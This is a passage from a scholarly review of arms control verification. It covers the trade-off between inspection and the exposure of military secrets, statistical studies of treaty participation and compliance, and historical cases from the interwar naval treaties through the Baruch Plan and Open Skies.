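The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. Inspectors need more access to find something that is small, can be produced quickly at many sites, or looks like a civilian product. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon, with a ban on turning it into weapons. A few large reactors and enrichment plants produce the material slowly and are hard to disguise. A state could turn the material into weapons at any of many military bases, and the work could look like ordinary tests of explosives. Inspectors enforcing a ban on that work would need access to those bases, where they would also see many unrelated military activities.

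The amount of monitoring needed also depends on the limit and on the state's nuclear capability. A state allowed a hundred nuclear weapons gains less from one hidden bomb than a state allowed none, so a limit of a hundred requires less monitoring than a limit of zero. A state with an advanced nuclear industry requires closer monitoring than one with little nuclear experience, because its secret programme would probably succeed sooner. The most ambitious agreements with the most capable states are therefore the hardest to monitor safely, regardless of how much either side wants them.

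The secrets that inspectors might see by accident depend on the inspected state. In one of Coe and Vaynman's hypothetical states, newspapers report freely on military affairs, and civilian companies own the sites that inspectors would visit. Visits there would reveal little that outsiders couldn't already read. In the other, the government controls the press, and the army runs the sites and helps keep the regime in power. Inspectors might discover corruption or dissent in the army, which could interest the regime's domestic enemies as much as its foreign ones. This second state has more to lose from inspections, but monitoring it is also more necessary, because other governments would otherwise know less about it.

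Dual-use technology can cause both difficulties at once. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach about limits on AI, gives the example of a fermenter that can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector has to look closely to know which one it is producing, and the plant around it may contain many commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

Coe and Vaynman use these differences to explain several outcomes. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but did not limit aircraft or armies. The superpowers agreed on inspections for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after finding a way to check missiles without revealing much else. Iraq obstructed inspectors at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal security.

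### Ways around the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside body could inspect B and tell A only whether B had complied. In principle this would remove the trade-off, since A would get its assurance without learning B's military secrets. In practice, both sides would have to trust the inspectors. A might fear that a biased agency would hide evidence of cheating, and B might fear that A's spies had joined the inspection team, as American spies reportedly did in Iraq.

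In the worked example, an international inspection agency could leak some of what it learned and still make a deal possible. No deal is possible if A's own inspectors would shift 2 units of conflict value per unit of detection, but the table shows that a shift of up to 0.8 is tolerable. The agency could therefore pass on up to two-fifths of the military value of what A's inspectors would have learned. If it passed on a quarter, the severe case would become the mild one. However, neither government could easily measure how much the agency leaked.

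Better sensors and more open societies also make agreement easier, because both allow more monitoring from outside and so reduce the need for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman suspect that electronic eavesdropping and satellite photography help explain why states made most of their arms control agreements in the second half of the twentieth century. They also predict that adversaries with open societies will reach agreements more often than adversaries with closed ones.

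Better satellites can help even when they cannot replace inspectors. In the severe case above, if satellites detected an attempt 55 per cent of the time instead of 30, they would still fall short of the 61 per cent needed for a deal without inspections. But inspectors would have much less to add, so they would expose less, and inspections that raised detection to between about 67 and 71 per cent would be both sufficient and safe.

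States could also avoid intrusive inspections by giving up a civilian technology. Coe and Vaynman point out in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles that an army might use, including civilian ones. A spy who saw one would have known it was a violation, so nobody would have needed to search factories. The economic cost would have been enormous, and their model doesn't cover bargains of this kind. But if a technology has few valuable civilian uses, states might lose less from a broader ban that is easier to check than from inspections.

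### Better sensors and better spying

Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that improved technology can make arms control harder, because a sensor that is better at finding violations may also be better at finding everything else. She assesses a new technology by three factors.

- **Unilateral monitoring** is what a state can observe without the other side's consent. Any improvement here makes agreements easier, because a satellite that already photographs a base exposes nothing new when its images are used to check a treaty.
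- **Demonstrable control** is the ability to limit what a monitoring tool collects and to prove that limit to the inspected state. Treaty rules can fix where a human inspector goes and how long the visit lasts, but not which way the inspector looks or what the inspector remembers. A mounted camera with a fixed view and resolution gives the host more control.
- **Concealment** cuts both ways. If states get better at hiding violations, agreements need more intrusive monitoring. If they get better at hiding unrelated secrets, inspections become safer. Many techniques do both.

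In Coe and Vaynman's terms, improved unilateral monitoring raises A's initial level of detection, and demonstrable control reduces how much each inspection shifts the value of conflict. Concealment can affect either the level of detection or the size of that shift. A government therefore can't judge a new sensor by its accuracy alone. It would also have to know what else the sensor could record, and whether the other side would believe the government's account of those capabilities.

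Vaynman applied the three factors to four technologies, and the table summarises her assessments. Three are forecasts based on how the technology works, while the assessment of satellites also draws on experience with them in treaties.

| Technology | Unilateral monitoring | Demonstrable control | Hiding violations | Likely effect on agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | Much better | Mostly irrelevant, since they need no access | Harder, though knowledge of their gaps helps cheats | More likely |
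| Drones | Better, but only at chosen times and places | Worse | Little direct effect | More likely without inspections; less likely if drones do the inspecting |
| AI | Faster analysis, with unpredictable errors | Much worse | Easier, through decoys and false images | Less likely |
| 3D printing | Mixed | Better, through digital production records | Easier, since production is small and mobile | Mixed |

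Small satellites also make some secrets not worth keeping, because inspectors do less harm by learning where a military base is if anyone can buy a picture of it. Commercial images also help with enforcement, because a government can show them to anyone. If it relies on its own spy satellites to accuse another government of cheating, it may have to reveal how good they are. Vaynman counted nearly 1,000 working satellites of the smallest class in April 2021, and companies and universities owned about 80 per cent of them.

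A drone that has permission to fly over one base can easily stray towards another, and the monitoring state could prove that its software prevents this only by revealing the software. The inspected state also has to worry about what an analyst's AI could infer by combining harmless-looking data with data from elsewhere. It used to know roughly which facts to hide, but now it may have to assume that any fact could expose a secret.

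Vaynman recommends that governments rely more on remote sensing that everyone can use, and that rivals develop inspection tools together so that both know what the tools can do. She also thinks that ordinary cameras and human eyes may remain the main instruments of inspection. They are not especially good at detecting violations, but both sides understand how much spying they allow. This argument is strong because an inspected state can plan much more easily when it knows what inspectors could learn. But it assumes that states fear uncertain exposure more than they value better detection. Vaynman supports that assumption with examples but does not measure it.

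### How far the model can be trusted

The formal game treats monitoring as a single choice by B between open and closed. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that real states bargain over where inspectors can go and how much notice they must give, but reply that bargaining would not help where every degree of openness between 0 and 1 is either insufficient or unsafe. This answers only part of the objection, because negotiators can also change the method of inspection so that the same chance of detection exposes less. In the worked example, that would mean moving from the bottom row of the table to a higher one, as happened in the talks on intermediate-range missiles. The model's "no deal" result is therefore best understood as no deal with the methods the two sides have thought of so far. Vaynman seems to share this view of the theory's limits. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control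 Orthodoxy*, criticise optimists for forgetting that cooperation has drawbacks and risks, but also pessimists for overstating the obstacles.

Leaving out the financial cost of inspections is a smaller problem. Coe and Vaynman concede that a high enough cost could prevent a deal by itself, but think this rare because inspectors are cheap compared with weapons or war. Arms control has other expenses too. Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control (1996) listed satellites and other national technical means, and research and development, separately from inspections. But all these costs together would matter much to the argument only if they consumed most of the gain from an agreement. The more serious omission is the inspector's motives. Coe and Vaynman's monitor receives its information automatically, so it is never tempted to skip a costly visit, as the inspector was in the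 inspection games. They may therefore overstate how well a given inspection system would deter cheating once the treaty was in force.

Another difficulty is that everyone in the model knows the payoffs and can calculate exactly how much monitoring is enough, which is 61 per cent. In real governments, people disagree about this, and Daley argues that the standard of "adequate" verification is a political judgement. He notes that neither side's quota in the test-ban talks came from a technical expert. He describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and domestic opponents use the doubt to demand more access. If he is right, the required level of detection can rise during negotiations even when the weapon and its secrets stay the same. Coe and Vaynman respond to the political account by arguing that safe access would satisfy the hawks. This seems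 true of opponents who sincerely fear cheating, but not of those who would find a reason to reject any treaty.

The model also can't show whether inspection builds trust, because A knows B's preferences from the beginning and no number of clean reports can change its opinion of B. Coe and Vaynman regard this as a strength, because enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. They also assume that monitoring can never reveal anything to B's advantage, because B would already have published it. But some reassuring facts may be hard to publish credibly. If a government truthfully announced that its army was not preparing to attack, other states might not believe it until their inspectors had visited the barracks. If so, inspection could make A less inclined to fight, and the trade-off would be milder than the model implies.

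#### The 40 per cent figure

Coe and Vaynman's abstract states that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all global arming in the past two centuries. The figure is a share of the world's military spending, adjusted for inflation, and covers arms races in three settings: Iraq and the United States from 1990 to 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. It does not measure how much of this arming the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman claim only that the trade-off probably accounts for a substantial portion of all failures to control arms, because a severe trade-off sometimes arose in each of these large arms races.

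To estimate how much military spending the trade-off accounts for, we would need to know how much of the spending in these rivalries an agreement could have prevented, and how often the trade-off prevented an agreement. If arms control could have cut that spending by a quarter, and the trade-off was to blame for half of the lost savings, it would account for 5 per cent of global military spending. These fractions are guesses, but they show that the trade-off could account for much less spending than a hurried reader might conclude from the statistic.

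The 40 per cent is uncertain. Coe and Vaynman took it from a dataset on national military capabilities and do not break it down by setting. The Cold War probably makes up a large part of it, and there are no official figures for what the Soviet Union spent. According to the online appendix, the CIA estimated Soviet military spending at 11 to 13 per cent of national output in 1978, while independent scholars in the late 1980s put it at 15 to 17 per cent. Newer data are also estimates. Our World in Data's *Military expenditure (constant US$)* (2026) has a series going back to 1816 that comes from a statistical model and doesn't adjust for differences in the cost of living between countries.

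#### The choice and reading of cases

Coe and Vaynman chose their three settings because they differed widely in period, weapons and type of state. This is a reasonable way to show that the trade-off is not limited to nuclear weapons or the Cold War. It can't show how common the trade-off is, because the cases are not a random sample of all the occasions when states might have limited arms.

The evidence about motives is also ambiguous. Krass thought that arguments about verification often stood in for other disagreements, but in his study for SIPRI he also accepts that most arms control proposals raise genuine concerns. Coe and Vaynman report in their appendix that the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and wanted the moral high ground. The refusal of such an offer is weak evidence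 about whether a sincere one would have succeeded. The confidential papers that Coe and Vaynman cite are better evidence than public speeches, since officials had less reason to posture in them. In several of these papers, officials do worry about what inspectors would see.

But they judge the severity of the trade-off largely by what officials thought while deciding whether to agree. A government that comes to want a treaty may also come to think inspections are less dangerous. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet leadership reassessed the risk at the same time as inspection methods improved, so this case is not enough to separate the two explanations. A stricter test would first rate each weapon and each state by the secrets inspectors could expose, without considering whether governments reached an agreement, and then compare the ratings with the outcomes.

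## Statistical studies of who joins and who complies

Statistical studies compare many states or agreements, so their conclusions depend less on a researcher's choice of examples. But states rarely agree to limit arms, so there are few agreements to study. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 since 1713, the date of the earliest she could identify, making them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Her broad definition covers any written agreement in which potential enemies restrain their weapons or military activities. It includes the Treaty of Versailles, which the winners of the First World War imposed on Germany, as well as demilitarised zones and treaties with worldwide membership, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

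### Political upheaval and the choice of monitoring

Vaynman tries to explain why some agreements provide for inspectors while others rely on each state's own reports. In her theory, this depends on what two rivals expected of each other and whether something has recently made them less certain. When expectations are stable, rivals on fairly good terms sign no treaty because they expect restraint anyway, and hostile rivals sign none because they expect cheating. A change of leader or public unrest makes the other government harder to predict. The friendlier rivals then hedge by writing down their understanding and adding light monitoring, such as reports or advance notice of exercises. The hostile ones may risk an agreement, but only with monitoring intensive enough to protect them if their suspicions prove right.

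In Vaynman's sense, a government is most uncertain when it sees a 50 per cent chance that the other side has a strong incentive to cheat, and fairly sure when it puts that chance at 10 or 90 per cent. Upheaval moves its estimate from either end towards the middle, but a hostile government does not have to become optimistic before it will sign.

This example uses invented numbers to show how similar upheavals can lead to different kinds of agreement. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a state if the other side complies. If the other side cheats, the state loses 8 under an informal understanding and 5 under a lightly monitored agreement. It loses nothing under an intensively monitored one, because it learns of the cheating in time. Light monitoring subtracts 0.5 from these payoffs and intensive monitoring subtracts 2.5, including the harm from exposed secrets. Having no arrangement is worth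 zero.

| Chance that the other side would cheat | Informal understanding | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2 | 8.0 | 6.5 | Informal understanding |
| 30% | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.5 | Light monitoring |
| 70% | −2.6 | −1.0 | 0.5 | Intensive monitoring |
| 90% | −6.2 | −4.0 | −1.5 | No agreement |

If upheaval raises a friendly government's estimate of the chance that the other side will try to cheat from 10 to 30 per cent, the government will want a lightly monitored agreement. A hostile government whose estimate falls from 90 to 70 per cent after upheaval will accept an intensively monitored one, although it still thinks the other side will probably try to cheat.

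Vaynman first tested the theory in her doctoral dissertation, also called *Enemies in Agreement* (2014). She assembled a dataset of agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007, including each agreement's monitoring provisions. She compared pairs of states, including pairs that signed nothing, and measured upheaval both by changes of leader or cabinet and by demonstrations, riots and strikes. She used one set of statistical models to estimate how upheaval affects the odds of signing any agreement, and another to estimate its effect separately for agreements with each type of monitoring. In the book, she also considers other influences, such as the balance of power and the cost of monitoring.

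After she controlled for other influences, both kinds of upheaval made an agreement more likely. Their effect on the type of monitoring depended on the two states' earlier relations, as her theory predicts.

Most upheavals still lead to no agreement. If two rivals had a 1 per cent chance of signing in an ordinary year, and upheaval doubled that chance, 98 out of 100 upheavals would produce no agreement. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining when agreements happen than for predicting one from a change of leader.

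### Whether the findings count against the fear of exposure

Vaynman's findings complicate the claim that intrusive terms keep states out. At 70 per cent in the table, only the intensively monitored agreement is worth signing, so a negotiator who dropped the inspections to make the treaty more attractive would lose it. If the theory is right, hostile states will often both demand inspections and fail to agree. A researcher who noticed this pattern might blame the inspections, when the real obstacle was the hostility that made them necessary.

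Exposure still matters in the theory. If the secrets at risk raised the cost of intensive monitoring from 2.5 to 3.5, the government at 70 per cent would not sign any agreement. American officials weighed this risk. Vaynman quotes Secretary of State George Shultz telling colleagues in 1988 that they would have to balance the intrusiveness they required against its impact on their own security.

Domestic upheaval could in principle help separate the effects of politics from those of secrecy, because Vaynman assumes that it can quickly change how a government sees its rival while the security risk of monitoring stays the same. This is plausible for a general strike, which doesn't make an air base less sensitive. But a new leader may also reassess how much secrecy is needed, as the Soviet leadership did before the 1987 missile treaty, Vaynman's main case. Data that record only a change of leader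 can't show whether inspections became acceptable because of that reassessment or because of the new uncertainty.

The direction of causation is also uncertain, since voters or party officials may choose a leader because they already want better relations with a rival. Nobody recorded what every government privately thought of every other over two centuries, so researchers have to infer these views from how the states behaved. A treaty signed by 50 states also creates 1,225 pairs of signatories, and counting each pair as a separate decision would greatly exaggerate the amount of evidence.

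Vaynman adds case studies from outside the Cold War. Relations between India and Pakistan thawed modestly in the 1990s, and both countries changed governments. In the Lahore Declaration of 1999, they promised to notify each other of missile tests, the kind of light monitoring she expects from a hedge. Egypt and Israel fought a war in 1973. Egypt then had food riots and Israel elected Menachem Begin, and in 1979 the two countries signed a peace treaty with limits on forces that inspectors checked. Both cases fit her theory, but other explanations are possible. India and Pakistan had just tested nuclear weapons, which gave them a new reason to avoid misunderstandings, and the United States had worked hard to bring Egypt and Israel together.

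### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) comes close to the stricter test of rating weapons by what inspectors could expose and only then looking at outcomes. It covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed so much over time that Vaynman and Volpe split them into periods, making 29 cases.

They rated each case on two qualities. The first, which they call distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where and how they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert the civilian version to military use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship needs, whereas a plant that enriches uranium for power stations could also enrich it for bombs. If the two uses look alike, verification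 requires closer monitoring.

The second quality is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe judged this by the technology's range of uses and its cost, since cheap technologies tend to spread. An inspector at a drone factory may learn about many military and commercial products, while one at a nuclear plant learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Integration is therefore a rough measure of how much inspection would expose, and they could assess it without asking whether officials had complained about inspectors.

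| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to identify** | 2 cases, both with agreements: long-range rockets after 1970 and early space technology | 16 cases, many with agreements, including warships, aircraft and artillery |
| **Military use hard to identify** | 6 cases, 3 with agreements: nuclear, chemical and early biological technology | 5 cases, 1 with an agreement: modern biotechnology |

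Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell a "dead zone", where states need close monitoring but can't risk what it would reveal. It contains cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

In the top right-hand cell, states often avoided exposure by doing without inspectors. They checked limits on eight kinds of weapon using only their own intelligence. When they needed inspectors, they restricted what those inspectors could do. The Korean Armistice Agreement of 1953, for example, allowed inspection teams to count weapons only at designated ports of entry. So arms control can sometimes cover a technology with many uses, provided that its military form is easy to recognise.

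The most relevant comparison for exposure is between the two cells in the bottom row. All eleven technologies there would need close monitoring, but inspections would reveal more about the five with many uses. States reached agreements on three of the six technologies with few uses and one of the five with many. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the counts alone are weak evidence, because if four agreements were distributed at random among the eleven technologies, the group of six would get at least three of them about a third of the time.

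Changes within a single technology provide more persuasive evidence. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch sites, so American intelligence could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributed this improvement to physical differences between the rockets and did not emphasise better satellites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments reached the SALT agreements.

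Military and civilian space technology, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s observers could distinguish a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb fairly easily, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for verification. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. Both armies and shipping companies had come to depend on satellites. Talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could put the United States at unacceptable risk by disclosing information. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to have less to hide, but in this case it was the open society that feared exposure.

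These histories don't rule out political explanations. The superpowers had reached rough nuclear parity by the time of SALT, which made limits more attractive to both. The Reagan administration was developing its own anti-satellite weapon, so it had reasons besides secrecy to avoid a ban. But the comparisons hold the rivals and the broad type of technology constant, which a count of unrelated weapons can't do.

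The nuclear case also suggests that exposure sometimes helps the inspected state. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but they mentioned no wider military danger. They also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would reduce any Soviet incentive to attack. Coe and Vaynman's model does not allow for this benefit.

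The coding relies heavily on judgement. The researchers weighed several attributes to reach each rating of high or low, and they already knew which technologies states had managed to limit. Their codebook lists the technology's attributes before the outcome, but knowing the outcome could still influence a coder. The theory is also hard to refute in places. Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention as support because the treaty has serious verification problems, even though they expected no agreement in that cell.

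Vaynman and Volpe were stricter about which technologies to include, leaving out components, means of production and others that are not weapons in themselves. In a quick rating of twelve such examples, ten would have fallen into the dead zone, including semiconductors and high-performance computers. No agreements limit any of these, so including them would have made the theory look stronger. Vaynman and Volpe decided that this would mislead, because states had little to gain from limiting such technologies in the first place. The lack of treaties on computer chips is therefore not evidence that inspection prevented them.

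### Joining treaties with many members

When treaties are open to many states, researchers can compare how many join those with demanding terms and how many join those without. Few have done this for arms control treaties. *Determinants of International Arms Control Ratification* draws heavily on earlier research about environmental and human rights treaties, where there are many more cases.

*Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) examined more than 200 global environmental treaties to test many scholars' assumption that demanding treaties attract fewer members. It analyzed different kinds of demands separately. Treaties with more specific obligations did have fewer members, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no such effect. Treaties that offered assistance tended to have more members.

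This is evidence against the idea that governments dislike monitoring in itself, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they fear exposing military secrets. Environmental monitoring often consists of a government's own reports on emissions or fish catches, and even a visiting inspector would seldom learn anything useful in a war. Coe and Vaynman would also expect monitoring to discourage few states when it reveals so little of military value. The finding may also reflect selection. If negotiators leave out monitoring when they expect important states to object, the treaties that include it would be those where it was least likely to keep anyone out.

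The Additional Protocol gives better evidence about inspection, because members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can accept or refuse it without leaving the treaty. The IAEA approved the standard text in 1997, and well over a hundred states have since brought a protocol into force. Most governments evidently find wider access for inspectors tolerable. But many of these states have little or no nuclear industry, so the protocol burdens them little, and their acceptance is weak evidence about states with more to protect.

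The motives of states that refuse are also hard to separate. Brazil, which enriches uranium, stated in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further obligations until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament, which is an objection to unequal treatment. But a few years earlier, Brazil had also restricted what IAEA inspectors could see of its centrifuges, to protect the design. Researchers would record Brazil as a refusal in a statistical model and could not learn from it which reason mattered more.

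A more informative study would compare states that have similar nuclear industries and alliances but differ in how many military or commercial secrets they have near their nuclear plants. If the fear of exposure is important, states with many secrets near their plants should accept the protocol later or less often. If status and resentment of the nuclear powers explain most refusals, those secrets should make little difference.

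### Compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has almost worldwide membership, and very few members have tried to build nuclear weapons. The treaty may have restrained them, or they may have joined because they did not want nuclear weapons anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued more generally, in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little that they would not have done otherwise.

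In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to separate the Non-Proliferation Treaty's own effect from selection, the possibility that states already inclined to comply are the ones that join. After adjusting statistically for the kinds of state that tend to ratify, they still found that ratification was associated with a lower chance of pursuing nuclear weapons. Kaplow (2022) also assesses the treaty and the institutions around it favourably in *Signing Away the Bomb*. These findings make it harder to attribute the treaty's good record to selection alone. But statistical adjustment can remove only differences that researchers can measure or infer. A government may privately decide to give up the bomb before it signs, and that decision may explain both its signature and its good behaviour while leaving little trace in the data.

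Even a perfect estimate of the treaty's effect would not isolate the effect of inspection. Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, so joining the treaty and accepting inspection go together. Members also make a legal promise, gain easier access to civilian nuclear technology, and risk penalties from their allies and trading partners if they break the promise. When members are less likely to seek the bomb than similar non-members, the difference combines all of these influences, and safeguards might account for most of it or very little.

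Comparing members with each other could help isolate the effect of inspections. Some states took years to bring their safeguards agreements into force after joining, and the Additional Protocol widened inspectors' access in some members but not others. These differences aren't random, however, so the selection effect could bias the comparison in either direction. Studies of membership therefore give some reason to think that a treaty with inspections can improve compliance, but they can't show how much the inspectors contribute, and they don't measure trust.

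### Agreements that never happened

Lists of treaties omit the agreements that states failed to reach, which are the cases that matter most to the claim that inspection keeps states out. Suppose rivals considered 100 possible limits on weapons, half of which needed inspections, and agreed on 10 of these and 30 of the rest. A list of treaties would include the 10 agreements with inspections, whose members may be content with them, but would omit the 40 proposals needing inspections that failed, and how many of them failed because of the inspections.

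Vaynman's data partly address this by including pairs of states that signed nothing. But two states may have no agreement because neither wanted one, because an informal understanding was enough, or because they disagreed about inspectors. In her theory, the first two years of a friendly understanding and the worst years of an arms race are both periods without a formal agreement, and they can be told apart only by judging the earlier relationship.

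Other researchers have included failed attempts in their data. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* compiles a dataset of agreements proposed since 1945, with the dates of signature and entry into force for those that got that far. Nelson's *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (2013) covers 42 successful and unsuccessful negotiations from 1945 to 2010. Nelson was mainly interested in how negotiators deal with uncertainty. She found that modest goals made agreements quicker and easier to reach but less durable, while a wide range of terms, including confidence-building measures, helped agreements last.

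Two of the cases Nelson studied in detail show that inspection was not the main obstacle in every failed negotiation. She attributes the failure of the long talks on reducing conventional forces in Cold War Europe to a lack of high-level interest, a weak sense of threat, and proposals that would have done little to reduce any threat that existed. She blames the failure of the 1986 Reykjavik summit on American plans for missile defence, lingering suspicion, and differences over how much an agreement should cover.

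Nelson also credits intrusive confidence-building measures with making the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty durable, after the earlier talks had failed. The treaty has since collapsed, so those measures evidently could not preserve it once relations between Russia and the West had deteriorated. With only 42 negotiations, a statistical model can't reliably separate the effect of inspection from the effects of the type of weapon, the period and relations between the parties.

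Even a complete list of proposals would omit ideas that governments considered but never proposed. Officials who expect a rival to refuse inspectors may drop an idea before anyone raises it abroad, so the list would miss cases in which inspection prevented an agreement. It could also include cases in which there was never much chance of an agreement, since officials may propose inspections because they expect a refusal, as American officials sometimes did during the Cold War.

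## Negotiations in which inspection was the obstacle, 1919 to 1999

Historians can find some of these abandoned ideas in private papers, along with the reasons officials gave one another when they did not expect rivals to read them. But even an honest memorandum can't show what the government would have done if inspection had been harmless. Its author may have had several reasons for opposing a treaty and written down the one that colleagues would find hardest to dispute. Historians can therefore learn most from episodes in which the risk of exposure fell or one side dropped its demand for inspectors, because they can see whether agreement followed.

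### Warships, aircraft and armies between the wars

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers, and the size and guns of each ship. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of the period's treaties, found no sign that the naval negotiators had even considered a supervisory body. Each navy relied on attachés (officers posted to embassies), spies and newspapers. These sources were enough because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty advised the Cabinet in 1932 that nobody needed inspectors to count ships or find out the size of their guns.

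Outsiders were worse at judging a ship's weight than at counting ships. Germany, which accepted similar limits in the 1930s, declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but the finished ship displaced more than 41,000. Cheating of this kind mattered less than building an extra battleship would have, and no navy could have hidden an extra battleship.

The British navy also had reason to avoid inspection, since it had learned a great deal about hunting submarines during the war and did not want to share that knowledge. The historian Joseph Moretz writes that Britain avoided a trap at the Washington conference by keeping outsiders away from its research establishments, factories and magazines.

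Armies and aircraft were harder to limit because a country could quickly turn airliners into bombers and conscripts into soldiers. Inspection could have helped, since Allied commissions had inspected Germany in the 1920s under the Treaty of Versailles and, according to the U.S. agency's study, measured its violations with remarkable accuracy. At the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, France wanted similar supervision for every country. The French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, argued that supervision was all the more essential because other powers had refused to promise France military help. The United Press Association reported in June 1933 that he also wanted a trial period of three or four years before any serious cut in French arms.

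British officials were alarmed by what inspection might reveal. In its 1932 memorandum, the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. The following year, the minister in charge of the navy spoke to colleagues about the "bareness of the cupboard". Officials worried about France as well as potential enemies finding out. Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to help France if Germany attacked, and French inspectors might have concluded that the promise was worthless. Accurate inspection therefore threatened to reduce trust between friendly countries.

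The Americans were willing to accept more inspection than the British. According to a U.S. State Department telegram of 1933, they would allow inspection of government-owned weapons at any time, but not international interference with private industry. In September 1933, the Northern Advocate, a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the heads of the British army and navy strongly opposed inspection of arsenals and dockyards. British policy eventually followed their view. In a telegram of February 1935 (*The American Delegate (Wilson) to the Secretary of State*), Wilson called Britain's refusal of on-the-spot investigation "a direct blow" to the French idea of a convention.

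The British fear was clearly sincere, since ministers expressed it in secret, but it is much less clear that it prevented a treaty. Hitler had withdrawn Germany from the conference in October 1933 and was rearming. France wanted inspection partly as a substitute for a military guarantee, so British consent would have met only one of its demands. At most, Britain's refusal removed any remaining chance of an agreement that Germany would probably not have joined.

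The interwar record also shows the danger of judging inspection by results. The U.S. agency's study found that the most closely supervised treaties had the most violations, which it attributed to the victors having imposed those treaties on the losers, who broke them when they could. But a lack of inspectors could also cause distrust. Japan let very few foreigners visit the Pacific islands it governed, and American officers became convinced that it was fortifying them in breach of the 1922 treaty. The study found no support for this in Japanese records, but the suspicion helped persuade American officials that Japan would not honour its commitments. Officers who had scorned inspection gradually came to want it.

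### The Baruch Plan and Open Skies

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mining to enrichment. The American experts who drafted the original scheme thought inspection of nationally owned plants would fail, because inspectors would have to judge what each government intended to do with its material. If the authority alone could run dangerous plants, finding one run by anyone else would prove a violation. Baruch added that no state should be able to veto punishment for violations.

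The Baruch Plan is a poor example of a treaty that inspection alone prevented, because a less intrusive plan would still have left the two sides divided over the veto and over who disarmed first. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed before any system of control began. Under the plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while Stalin, who was already building one, would have had to stop. Soviet diplomats also attacked the plan as interference in their country's internal affairs, and inspectors searching for uranium would certainly have seen a great deal. In 1947 the Soviet government offered periodic inspection of declared atomic plants, which the Americans considered far too little.

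American intelligence officials had their own doubts about inspection. In a 1951 report that Coe and Vaynman found in the archives, CIA analysts studied what the United States and the Soviet Union would each learn if inspectors checked a census of their armed forces. They called the aims of protecting American secrets and forcing Soviet disclosure "largely contradictory". They expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily from detailed inspection of atomic research, about which it knew little. They expected the United States to learn more about general conditions, such as the economy and military training standards, because Soviet society was so closed. The analysts recommended limits on inspection even though only unrestricted access would ensure full Soviet disclosure. A second memorandum in 1954 again warned that the Soviet Union might exploit any such system.

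The CIA papers are good evidence that officials took exposure seriously before any negotiation gave them a reason to exaggerate their concern. They don't show that this concern decided policy. A year after the second memorandum, Eisenhower offered to let the Soviet Union photograph the whole United States.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, dismissed this Open Skies proposal as spying. Some of Eisenhower's advisers had expected a refusal and valued the offer partly as propaganda. In 1956 American U-2 aircraft began to fly over the Soviet Union without permission, and a Soviet missile shot one down in 1960. Satellites then replaced the aircraft. The Soviet government at first condemned them too, but in 1963 it dropped its objection without explanation. Krass points out in his study for SIPRI that accepting satellites after rejecting Open Skies looks illogical, since satellites came to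 supply the main data for American nuclear targeting, as the Open Skies flights would have done. He thinks Soviet officials had realised they would benefit from satellites of their own; satellites were also much harder to stop than aircraft.

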